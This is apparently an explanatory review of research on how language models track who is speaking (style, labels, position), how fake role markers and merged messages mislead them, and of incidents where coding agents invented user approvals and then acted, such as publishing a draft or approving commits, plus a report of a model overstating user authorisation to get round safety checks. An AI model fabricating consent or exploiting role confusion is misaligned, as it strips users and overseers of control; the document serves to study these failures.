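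The stylistic cue can be as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning begins directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a line. Only the version without the space strongly raised the reasoning score.

One conversation in one model is thin evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four models. They kept the messages that people had written and had each model write its own replies. They then compared the correct labels with a version in which a tool label covered the whole conversation. The results for the people's messages were as follows:

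| Model | User score, user label | User score, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

A model that identified the speaker by the label would have scored near zero in the middle column. The label affected the assistant's replies even less, and they still had assistant scores of 85% to 98% under a tool label. The label lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points, a much smaller effect than that of the writing.

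A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations without showing that the model uses it to generate text. To argue that the model does use it, Ye and colleagues rely mainly on experiments with attacks, in which the probe's reading of planted text predicted what the model did.

### Earlier text and later text

System messages have no distinctive style that a model could use in the same way, but they usually come first. To test whether gpt-oss-20b relies on that position, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed the labels, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system message at token 100. The unlabelled text at the beginning had a system score close to 100%, although none of it was system text. The score fell almost steadily with each later token, and the real system message scored about 5%. Even when the system message came first, its system score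 dropped quickly as the message went on.

This could help explain why long system prompts lose influence over a model. In 160 cases where the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, Ye and colleagues used the ratio of system score to user score to predict which one gpt-oss-20b would follow. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ratio scored 0.74, while the number of tokens scored 0.59. They tested only this model and warn that developers train models to handle system prompts in very different ways.

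Position also affects which instructions a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, with no attempt to deceive. For example, one line might ask for field names in one style of capitalisation and another line for a different style, so that a program could check which the model had obeyed. The researchers kept the wording the same and changed the lines' positions and roles. They ran most of the models both with and without reasoning, which made 26 configurations.

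When both lines were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. So the boundary between messages affects which line these models follow, even when the words and their order stay the same. A document pasted above a request comes first in the same message, which would favour any instruction it contains. However, Laddha and colleagues mostly used one-line instructions addressed to the model, and a model is much less likely to take a sentence inside a long contract as an instruction addressed to it.

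The system role gave less protection than its rank suggests. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6% to 17% of decided cases, and Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76%, but their policy was in a developer message, which ranks just below the system message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every configuration followed the policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in a user message with a plain-text heading that named the source. The templates also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the role from the effect of being next to those definitions.

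One of these results is hard to reconcile with the idea that late system text has almost no special status. When the policy came last, the gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time if it was in a real developer message, but only 54% to 63% of the time if it was in a user message with a heading. If the models had ignored the role at later positions, they should have followed both versions equally often. But the studies differ in several ways. Ye and colleagues inserted a system message into shuffled text and measured activations, while Laddha and colleagues used a developer message in an orderly conversation and measured obedience. A model can also recognise a system message and still follow someone else's instructions.

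In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues sorted eight models into three groups by how the source of an instruction affected them. Some gave extra weight to instructions in the system message, some gave them less weight than their handling of the same conflict within one message would predict, and for some the source made little difference.

### Asking the model who said what

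Edelman and colleagues used a more direct test, "Who Said What", which also works on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot read. They give a model a conversation, pick a snippet of a few tokens that occurs exactly once in it, and ask whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. They then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No".

The test has two versions, which separate content from structure. In the misleading-content version, the researchers take ordinary conversations between users and agents and merge several consecutive messages into one. For example, a tool result, the assistant's comment on it and the user's next request may all appear under a single tool label. The researchers then ask the model which role a passage from the middle belongs to. The correct answer is the role in the label, even though the passage is written in the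 style of another role.

The fake-structure version fills the messages with random web text, so the content doesn't indicate who sent them. It also adds ordinary text inside a message that imitates the template's markers and role words. A model that distinguishes real special tokens from imitations will ignore these strings, but a model that looks for anything resembling a message header will assign the text after them to the wrong role.

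The models failed in different ways. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made mistakes with misleading content, but it did with fake structure. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. Qwen3.5-27B answered every question correctly on unaltered conversations and none correctly on either altered version. Edelman and colleagues conclude that models rarely use the correct method and that each relies on its own mixture of cues.

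Edelman and colleagues report that their results seem to depend on the exact wording of the question, and they do not claim that any model uses the same mixture in every context. They also tried several styles of imitation marker on each model and kept the one that worked best, so the fake-structure results show how badly a model can do. An imitation marker that turned up by chance might cause fewer errors.

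### A toy model in three stages

Edelman and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on an artificial language to see how training could produce such mixtures. Its conversations consist of user, tool and assistant messages made of random tokens. Users and tools draw their tokens from different distributions, which gives each a recognisable style without any meaning. The assistant has two distributions, one for replying to users and one for replying to tools. To predict the assistant's tokens well, the model has to work out whether a user or a tool sent the previous message.

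Training imitates the main stages that a chat model goes through:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations have no separators at all, and the other 10% mark each message with a role word and ordinary tokens that serve as markers. The model learns to predict every token.
2. In instruction tuning, every message has real special tokens, and only the assistant's text counts towards the loss.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations include user or tool messages written in the other role's style. The assistant's replies still follow the true role, so the model has to stop trusting style.

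After the second stage, the model was almost perfect on normal conversations, and imitation markers did not mislead it. But when a tool message contained text from the user's distribution, the model replied as if to a user. It attended almost entirely to nearby content tokens rather than to the role words.

The third stage corrected this error, and the model now handled misleading content well, but it mistook imitation markers for real ones. Its attention had moved to the latest role word that seemed to begin a message, whether the marker was real or an imitation. No example in the second or third stage contained an imitation marker, so those stages could not have taught the model the difference. The first stage may even have taught it to treat imitations as real, because the ordinary markers there were genuine.

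The attention patterns are averages over 64 training runs of a two-layer model, and a three-layer model gave similar results. The toy conversations leave out nearly everything that makes real text difficult, but they still show that a model can get better at one kind of role tracking without learning the correct rule. When Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on one kind of misleading text, the improvement carried over poorly to the other kind.

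### Does style dominate?

Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides labels, while Edelman and colleagues conclude that each model uses a mix of cues. These conclusions differ partly in emphasis. Edelman and colleagues describe the earlier paper as proposing that models rely on style alone, but Ye and colleagues found that position and plain statements about who is speaking also had an effect. Both groups agree that models give too much weight to cues that anyone can imitate.

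Researchers still disagree about how far the result generalises. Ye and colleagues present the dominance of style as a basic property of how models represent text, based on tests of four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Style alone almost never misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, which makes it a counterexample if its answers reflect how it tracks roles. The toy model suggests that this difference may come from training. Heavy training against misleading content may shift a model from style towards structure, so models at different stages of that training would rely on different mixtures of the two.

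The difference could also come from the measurements. A probe reads the activations at the passage, mostly in the middle layers. In "Who Said What", the model answers after reading the rest of the context and a question about the source, so it can look back at the label. A model could therefore represent a passage as user text while reading it and still answer correctly when asked. Only their developers can run probes on GPT-5.4 or Gemini to test this.

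The evidence so far suggests that models use a mixture of cues that varies from model to model, rather than following a general rule that style matters most, although style was clearly the stronger cue in the open-weight models that Ye and colleagues probed.

### When only the label changes

Labels still affect models, since the probes could not work if a label left no trace on neutral text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, measured how much the label matters when the style gives no clue to the speaker. They wrote short, neutral descriptions with no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions. They put each text into an assistant message, a user message and a system message, and compared the model's activations across the three.

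In the formula below, D is the distance between two versions of the same text, and the letters A, U and S stand for assistant, user and system:

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each of them. Then R_A is 2 / 8, or 0.25, while the ratio for each of the other two versions is 8 / ((8 + 2) / 2), or 1.6. A low R_A means that the model sets text in its own role apart from everything else. Li and colleagues call this difference a self-index. They count a layer as having one if R_A is the lowest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the texts, and a model as having one if any layer after the first third of the network does.

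Li and colleagues tested 25 open-weight models and found a self-index in 13. They also asked each model who wrote the text, and counted it as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" clearly more often when the text was in the assistant role. Seven models did so, and all seven were among the 13 with a self-index. The probability of that overlap would be 0.004 if the two abilities were unrelated. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for text in its own role and at most 0.07 for the same text in other roles. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture but no self-index, so something else must cause the difference. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is training in which a model acts as an agent and has to keep its own records apart from other text, but they have not tested this.

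They also edited the activations of six models, replacing the part that carried the self-index with the values from the user version of the text. The models then almost never claimed the text as their own. The reverse edit made them claim text from a user message, although the strength of this effect varied widely. Random edits of the same size had little effect. The edits also changed behaviour in a guessing game where the right move depended on who had written an earlier message, in models that could play it reliably. The game included no question about authorship. These results are stronger evidence than a probe reading because they show that the models used the signal.

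Models sometimes rely on more than the role word to work out who is speaking. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning section to the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues left this section out and ran the model without reasoning, the probability that it recognised its own text fell from 0.79 to 0.10. In that mode, the model relied mostly on the empty section, which a change to the template could remove.

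Both lines of work include gpt-oss-20b. It has a self-index and recognises its own messages when the text is neutral, but in the gardening conversation the style of its reasoning outweighed the user label. These findings would be consistent if the model uses both cues and follows the stronger one when they conflict.

Changing the label on a text can also change what a model says about it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. They also put the same statement in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory in the system role. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the statement, and the best label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude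 Sonnet 4 rejected false arithmetic 53% of the time in its own reasoning and 93% in a user message.

The role label does not explain all of the improvement. The relabelled statement was a second copy in its own message, which made it easier to single out. In a test on one model, setting the statement apart without a role label produced part of the improvement. Each combination also had only 30 problems. But the statement's style stayed the same, so a model that judged by style alone would have had no reason to treat the version with a role label differently.

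### Harmless transcripts

A model can assign the wrong role to text that nobody wrote to deceive it. Much of the text in these experiments was harmless, even in the studies of attacks. The gardening conversation inside a user message is, in effect, a pasted chat transcript, and gpt-oss-20b represented its old assistant replies as assistant text. The version with tool labels resembles a transcript that an agent fetched. The merged messages in "Who Said What" also came from ordinary conversations.

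Ye and colleagues had each model read its own earlier replies, so the style matched exactly, unlike in a typical paste. The style also matches when someone pastes in an earlier chat with the same model. The support chatbot in the shop's server log may run on a different model and write differently, and a human support agent would certainly write differently. No one has measured how quickly the effect weakens as the style becomes less like the model's own.

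Transcripts often contain written speaker names too. Ye and colleagues found that putting a plain "User:" in front of a sentence raised that sentence's user score, but they tested this only on adversarial sentences. The spelled-out markers in the shop's log resemble the imitation markers that Edelman and colleagues used. However, they come from whatever system the shop's chatbot runs on, and nobody chose them for their ability to mislead the model reading the log. It is unknown how often leftover markers like these confuse a model.

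Most of the evidence linking misattribution to behaviour also comes from adversarial text. In both groups' attack experiments, models were more likely to obey planted text when they attributed it to a more trusted role. No comparable experiment shows that a model with a high assistant score on an old chatbot reply will later refer to that reply as its own or act on an old customer's request. Ye and colleagues also connect role confusion to invented user turns, which happen without an attacker.

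The effect of length is uncertain for the same reason. In forged reasoning, the reasoning score started low and rose as the model read on, and Ye and colleagues suggest that long exposure to text in a role's style could increase the confusion. If that also holds for harmless text, a 60,000-token transcript would be riskier than a short one. The harmless conversations in their study had only one or two exchanges, so they don't show whether it does.

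*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on shared assistants, reports a related problem in ordinary use. In households, care settings and shared vehicles, assistants linked one person's conversation history to another person. Some of these errors may come from the software that stores the history, but they also concern which person is speaking. The standard roles do not record this, because every person's words have the same user label.

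A pasted transcript creates the same difficulty, and here sensitivity to style is useful. In the log example, one user label covers everything, but the change from timestamps and error codes to an ordinary sentence shows where the employee's question starts. If the log ended with a customer asking when checkout would be back, however, that line would sound as much like a user as the employee's question below it, and the model couldn't tell from the label or the style which one to answer.

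## Why do messages appear that the user never sent?

In 2026, users of coding agents reported that instructions and approvals they had never typed appeared in their conversations as their own. This differs from a model misjudging who wrote a line in a pasted log, because somebody did write that line. Some of the messages users reported came from the model and some from the harness, and the visible conversation often doesn't show which.

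### Approvals nobody gave

On 27 January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer noticed a new kind of error in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases. In one, Dwyer asked the agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five real typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it answered "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the typos and deployed the article again.

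In the other case, the agent failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to retry the missing routes. A reply then appeared that thanked the agent, picked out a fare of $875 and promised to check another website by hand. Dwyer had not written that either. Neither mistake did lasting harm, but the first could have, because the agent had permission to publish without asking.

Dwyer (2026) collected further cases in April in *Claude mixes up who said what*. One is a Reddit user's screenshot in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive AI chip) and then attributed the instruction to the user. The programmer nathell shared a session in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and then approved the commit in nathell's name.

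Also in April, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, described agents that ran in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, the agents sometimes produced, unprompted, a message that began with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages contained instructions to monitor differently, which the agents followed. The post reported this behavior in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

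A commenter there quoted a session with Opus 4.6 from the end of March. The model had asked whether to commit its changes. A notice then arrived that a background agent had finished, followed by a message that approved the commit and asked for a change to a default setting. The model had read one file when the user interrupted to object. It called the message strange, agreed that the user hadn't written it and made no changes.

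The problem predates these cases and is not specific to Anthropic. In *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user described testing an earlier Gemini model with questions about a document they had left out. Gemini answered correctly from general knowledge, then wrote the user's next message, which promised to provide the text and included one. In another example, Gemini completed a Spanish grammar exercise, praised the answers, started a second exercise and praised those answers too. The praise could be a teacher's turn that the model invented or the model's comment on its own work.

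### What a raw token log would show

Suppose the model that read the shop's server log ends its answer by asking whether to restart the payments service. The words "yes, go ahead" then appear in the conversation, and the employee didn't type them. To find out what happened, an investigator would need a raw token log. This lists every token in order and records which request it belonged to and whether the software supplied it or the model generated it. The log would look different for each of four causes:

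| Cause | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| The model writes the turn itself | The model generated "yes, go ahead" as ordinary text inside its own turn, before any end marker |
| A stop token is missing or ignored | The model's question ends with an end marker that did not stop generation, or with no end marker where one belongs, and the model went on to generate a user label and the approval |
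| The harness inserts or mislabels a message | The approval is in the input to a later request under the user label, and the model either never generated it or generated it under a different label |
| The model misattributes existing text | The approval is under its correct label, such as assistant or tool, no user message contains it, and later output attributes it to the employee |

The model can write a user turn even if the stop token works. "Human:" normally consists of ordinary tokens, so generating it in the middle of an answer doesn't end the model's turn, and the serving software receives no signal to stop.

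One incident can also have several causes. A model might write an approval inside its own answer, the harness might save it under the user label, and the model might then act on it in the next turn. Software usually hides special tokens from users, so these causes can look the same on screen. Dwyer's articles, the LessWrong post and the reports from Cursor users contain screenshots and transcripts rather than token logs, so readers have to infer the causes from the wording of the messages and from what the companies have confirmed.

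### Two faults at once in Cursor

The best-documented case comes from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. On 27 May 2026, a user was working with Opus 4.7 when the agent offered options A, B and C. A message then appeared that read "我选B" ("I choose B"). The text had "Human:" and a date and time in front of it, and was inside the tags that Cursor puts around real requests. The user had not chosen anything, but the agent treated the message as real input. Other messages followed, including "[Stop]" and several requests to continue an interrupted response. The user's account showed a series of expensive requests within a few minutes.

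In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, the forum thread about this incident, Cursor staff confirmed two faults. First, the harness is meant to ask the model to continue when a reply breaks off, but it sometimes did so after a complete reply. Second, the model copied the structural tags of its prompt into its own output. Cursor had not escaped those tags (marked them as plain text), so the copies could look like a real user message. The staff said the two faults together created the loop that used up the user's quota.

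So the user saw false messages from two sources. The harness inserted the request to continue, which a token log would show as input, and the model generated the choice of option B, which the log would show as output. The staff did not explain how one fault set off the other. The model may have already finished its answer when it was told to continue, so it generated the most likely text to follow a list of options, which is the user's choice.

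Staff later wrote that the false requests to continue should be much less common in current versions, but they were still tracking the fake "Human:" blocks and had no date for a fix. This difference would make sense if the first fault lies entirely in Cursor's code and the second depends partly on how the model behaves. By then the user had received about $30 in compensation and stopped using the product.

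A second thread, *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, shows the harness fault without the copied tags. About five seconds after Opus 4.7 finished a reply, the agent began another step without any input from the user. Its reasoning mentioned that the user had reported an interruption. The harness had added that report to the input, and the model had read it correctly, but the user thought the model had made a false statement.

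### Other messages from the harness

*The Message You Never Sent*, by Wu Long, describes a fault like Cursor's in another agent program, OpenClaw. When the main model reached its rate limit, OpenClaw retried with a different model and the user received a normal answer. But in the saved history, OpenClaw had replaced the user's message with its own recovery prompt. This goes further than adding a message, because if a later request includes that history, the model cannot tell what the user originally asked.

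A harness can also give the user label to text that wasn't written to look like a user's. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 17,305 events with that label in the stored history of 88 Claude Code conversations and found that 86.7% were not plausibly typed by a person. They were mainly tool results and templates that Claude Code had inserted. These labels come from storage files, so the count doesn't show exactly how the text was marked when the model read it. Still, anyone who used the label to search those files for the user's words would mostly find other text.

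This habit may help explain two of the false approvals. In both nathell's session and the one from the end of March, the model asked the user a question, background work finished, and then an approval appeared. According to nathell, Claude Code passed updates on the background commands to the model as though they were user input. The model would then have begun a new turn with its question still unanswered, and it supplied the answer itself.

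Anthropic has since changed Claude Code in ways that fit this explanation. Notices about background tasks now include an explicit statement that no human input has occurred, which is meant to stop the agent from acting on fabricated approvals. A separate fix stopped Claude Code from treating scheduled tasks and automatic triggers as keyboard input. Before that fix, such a trigger could approve an action that was waiting for the user's consent without the model inventing anything, because the harness itself had misclassified the trigger as user input.

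### When the model writes the message

Dwyer at first suspected that the harness was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages. The wording counts against this, because reasoning traces usually go over the request and the results so far, whereas these messages thanked the agent, overruled it or gave it new orders. The reply about flights even made a plan for the user, which a harness that only moves or relabels text could not have composed.

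In the excerpt from the end of March, Claude Code displayed a symbol beside the objection that the user typed, but not beside the false approval that the model acted on. This suggests that the model wrote the approval. Dwyer also added to the April article that people had seen similar errors with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, which a bug in Claude Code alone could not explain.

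Agents also have more practice at writing such messages than ordinary chat models do. When an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, a second copy of the model with its own context, it writes the instructions for that copy. Dwyer had the impression that Claude Code was using subagents more, and less well, around the time the errors began. No one has tested whether this practice makes a model more likely to write instructions to itself.

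*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a later page, suggests that missing text can prompt a model to invent a message. It summarises user reports from around June 2026. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once, and if one fails, it may cancel the others, whose results then come back empty. In one report, Opus 4.8 filled the gap with made-up tool output and a made-up instruction from the user. The page recommends going back to Opus 4.7, the model in both Cursor threads. The account is second-hand, and the independent developer who wrote it sells a guide to such faults. It does not prove a cause, but it is a reason to examine the original reports.

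In late July 2026, users found a way to trigger something similar on purpose. They sent Claude Opus 5 a message that seemed to break off, such as "see the below" followed by a dash, and the model often replied with text that would have fit as the rest of the message. One user's screenshots showed replies that began with a bare colon, as if the model was finishing someone else's sentence. Those screenshots prompted tests by the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, whose post *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026) reports on 649 prompts made of punctuation.

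Nicholls, in *What Claude saw below*, produced several hundred such replies from Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. One asked for a darker version of a story about a duck and for the user's name at the end. Another was a dialogue with the speakers labelled "Human" and "Assistant". These replies appeared on screen as Claude's, so people were unlikely to think the user had typed them. The model wrote as though the user's turn had not ended, although in a token log each reply would follow a correctly closed user message and a correct assistant label.

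Some users suspected they were seeing other people's private messages. That would be a serious fault in the service rather than in the model. Nicholls couldn't rule it out but thought it very unlikely. Even the messages in a user's voice contained phrases typical of Claude, and many included details from Nicholls's own saved memories, which another customer's conversation would not have contained.

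### "That was your message"

After a false message appears, users often ask the model where it came from, but the answers are poor evidence. Claude insisted that Dwyer had written the instruction to deploy, but in the late-March session it accepted at once that the user hadn't written the approval. In both cases the model may have been describing its context accurately, or it may have been guessing.

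The label on the message would settle this. If Claude Code saved "Please deploy" under the user label, Claude correctly read a false record. If it saved the message under the assistant label, Claude misattributed its own words. Ye and colleagues' finding that style can outweigh labels makes the second explanation plausible, because the message sounded like something a user would write. The model's agreement in the other session doesn't show that it had checked the label, because the user had just said "I didn't type that" and the model would have given the same answer by simply accepting that statement.

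Replies to unfinished prompts give a clearer example, because the user knows exactly what the prompt contained. According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post from the same period, the model consistently claimed that its strange output had come from the user's prompt. The prompt was only a few words and a dash, while the output could be a story or a mathematical proof, so the model had both written the text and misattributed it.

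### Do long conversations cause it?

In the April article, Dwyer relayed users' impression that the error tends to happen when a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the most text a model can read at once. Nobody has published counts of the error.

Reports about Cursor partly support this. Its staff said that the false requests to continue occur more often in long sessions, and the user in the second thread had filled about 74 to 75% of the available context. But that fault is in the harness, so the reports are weak evidence about whether a model is more likely to invent a message when its context is nearly full.

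Long conversations would produce more reports of invented messages even if length had no effect on the chance at each turn. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, a 10-turn session would have a 1% chance of containing an invented message, and a 300-turn session would have a 26% chance. Agents that monitor training runs take many turns with no one watching, so they would be among the first to show the problem. Recording where in the session each invented message appears would separate the two explanations. If only the number of turns matters, the messages should be spread evenly, but if a full context causes them, they should cluster towards the end.

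The context doesn't have to be nearly full for these messages to appear. Nicholls got text in the style of a user from Opus 5 with prompts of three words and a dash, although saved memories added some text to the context.

### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic has said little in public about its models inventing user messages. In April 2026, around the time Dwyer suspected that the error had returned, Anthropic published a review of complaints about Claude Code's quality. It traced the complaints to three changes, including a new default reasoning effort and an instruction to write less. Neither of those two would explain a message written as if by the user. Anthropic's staff and tests at first failed to reproduce the problems, which shows how hard such faults are to investigate.

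Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, comes closer to describing this problem. It describes the model as less likely than earlier ones to "hallucinate inputs", which could cover invented user messages as well as invented files or tool results. The card also reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. That problem is related, but the log would contain a real permission from the user, which the model exaggerated.

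Nicholls found no public comment from Anthropic on the unfinished prompts. From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer reliably trigger the effect in Opus 5 and suspected it had been fixed, although the effect still occurred in Opus 4.8.

### Making a model write the user's turn

If the model wrote the false approvals, it must be able to write convincing user messages. In April 2026, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this ability in 11 open-weight models: eight Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7. Each model answered a question and then wrote the next message under the user label. The questions came from five datasets: 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, prompts from IFEval and IFBench that test whether a model can follow precise instructions, and difficult science questions from GPQA Main and GPQA Diamond.

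A message counted as a genuine follow-up if it referred to something specific in the conversation, reacted to it or built on it. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, read the question, the answer and the new message. It explained its reasoning, chose one of eight descriptive labels and decided whether the follow-up was genuine. To check these decisions, AI researchers judged samples without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed with gpt-5.4-mini in 90.5% of cases.

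Most messages were not genuine, so two judges would often agree by chance. A measure called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.726, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement. The judge did much better than chance, but it still made errors that matter when the measured rates are close to zero. Agreement on the eight labels was only 58.5%, so the breakdown by type of failure is less reliable than the overall rates.

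At temperature 0, hardly any follow-ups on GSM8K were genuine. The highest rate among the 11 models was 1.4%, and six models produced none. Larger models were better at mathematics but no better at producing genuine follow-ups. The table gives percentages for the Qwen3.5 models on GSM8K. The second number in the last three names shows how many parameters are active for each token.

| Model | Correct answers | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 0 | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 1 |
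|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8B | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| 2B | 62.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 4B | 86.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| 9B | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| 27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| 35B-A3B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| 122B-A10B | 95.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| 397B-A17B | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 |

At temperature 0, Qwen3.5-27B repeated the original question every time on GSM8K. On GPQA Diamond, the same model went from 1.5% at temperature 0 to 35.9% at temperature 1. This rise shows that the model had the ability, but its most likely output usually did not show it.

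Other models responded differently. The larger gpt-oss model stayed at 0.1% on GSM8K even at temperature 1, while the smaller one reached 47% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers generated only one message per question at each temperature, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### What the failures looked like

Each family of models usually failed in its own way. The next table gives the percentage of messages with each label across the five datasets.

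| What the model wrote as the user | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The original prompt again | 78.5 | 11.9 | 20.2 |
| The assistant's answer, repeated or continued | 0.0 | 70.2 | 23.0 |
| A plan for answering | 0.4 | 6.8 | 43.0 |
| Almost nothing | 16.6 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Malformed text | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| A new task | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

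After correctly working out how many arm-wrestling matches a man had lost, Qwen3.5-27B copied the question character for character. The larger gpt-oss model solved a problem about bolts of fabric, then wrote a user message checking whether its answer had the right format. GLM-4.7 wrote a CV for a school leaver and followed it with an account of the thinking behind the CV. The rare successes were often short and specific. For example, GLM-4.7 once wrote a user message complaining that the concise version of a cover letter was still too long.

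These failures would be hard to recognise in a product. If a model repeated the user's request under the user label, the user would probably think the software had sent it twice. If the model repeated its own answer under the user label, the harness would seem to have mislabelled it. Only a fluent new message is obviously the model's invention. The public reports may therefore contain mostly fluent messages, and a model that invents user turns could be causing some apparent software faults.

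### A question waiting for an answer

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried cutting off roughly the last quarter of the assistant's answer. GLM-4.7's rate of genuine follow-ups on GSM8K rose from 1% to 55%, while Qwen3.5-27B still produced none. After one answer that stopped in the middle of a calculation, GLM-4.7 wrote "Complete your answer." as the user.

In another test, they added a general question such as "What do you think?" to the end of the answer. On IFBench, this raised the rate for the larger gpt-oss model from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7's rate barely changed, from 4.7% to 5.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B wrote exactly the same message as before in almost 94% of cases.

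In the Claude cases involving flights and commits, Claude had just asked the user a question when it wrote the false reply. For some models, an open question makes a convincing reply much more likely once they are writing as the user. The experiment did not include Claude, and model families differ too much to assume that Claude would respond like gpt-oss.

The type of conversation also mattered. Qwen3.5-2B produced genuine follow-ups 36.7% of the time in real conversations about health, where people had written follow-ups, compared with 2% or less on the benchmarks. A benchmark question is usually complete after one answer, so a new or repeated question is a reasonable guess at what comes next. The low rates on GSM8K may therefore underestimate how well these models can imitate a user in the middle of a long task.

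Training for collaboration raised the rates but sometimes reduced accuracy. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's rate on IFBench rose from 1% to 48%, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning with the same aim raised the rate to 10% without harming accuracy. Training an assistant to anticipate what users want may also make it better at writing their messages.

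None of this shows how often a model starts a user turn by itself. The number of convincing invented messages depends on two rates:

convincing invented messages per reply = user turns opened per reply × share of those turns that sound like a user

If a model opened a user turn in 1 of every 10,000 replies and 22% of those turns were convincing, it would produce 22 convincing invented user messages per million replies. The experiment measures only how often the turns are convincing, because the researchers opened every user turn themselves. No developer has published how often a deployed model opens one.

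## Do models take on the voice of the authors they are given to read?

A model can stop in the right place, write nothing in the user's name and still sound like someone else. Suppose a user pastes in an interview with Marta Ruiz, an invented restaurant owner, and asks for a one-sentence summary. Ruiz says that delivery apps are "bleeding us dry" and that the city should ban them. A plain summary would be "Ruiz, who has run a restaurant for twenty years, wants the city to ban delivery apps because their fees consume her profits." The model could depart from this by borrowing her style, her stance or her identity:

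| What the model borrows | What the summary might look like |
|---|---|
| Style (vocabulary, register or formatting) | "Ruiz says the apps are bleeding her kitchen dry and the city should boot them out." |
| Stance (her opinion, stated as the model's own) | "Delivery apps are destroying local restaurants, and the city should ban them." |
| Identity (speaking as her) | "I've run my restaurant for twenty years, and the apps take everything I make." |

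The summary that borrows Ruiz's style is still accurate. The summary that borrows Ruiz's stance may only have left out "Ruiz says". Asking the model what it thinks of delivery apps would help show whether it had adopted Ruiz's opinion. The summary that borrows Ruiz's identity is false, because the model has never run a restaurant.

### Words that survive a summary

Summaries often keep the wording of their source. In an example from *Value Over Language Model* (2026), a paper on detecting original contributions in writing, a model condensed an article about a Christmas song and then reconstructed it, and the phrase "melancholic melody and heartfelt lyrics" was unchanged after both steps. Better methods of extracting the content largely fixed the problem. The example doesn't show how often this happens, and a language model had written the original article, so its wording was already the kind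 a model would choose.

Models can also imitate a style when the task calls for it. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), models continued human-written texts. Some matched the original style very closely, while others differed from it greatly. The human writers' style also changed significantly between the first and second parts of their texts, so a measure of borrowing has to allow for normal variation within a document. Because the models were asked to continue the texts, these results don't show how often a source's style carries over into a summary or an answer.

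### What moves a model from its default persona

A model could also change its manner without copying any particular phrase, by departing from the persona that post-training gave it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this departure in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations while it answered a fixed set of questions. They also recorded the model answering as itself. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

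axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation across the characters

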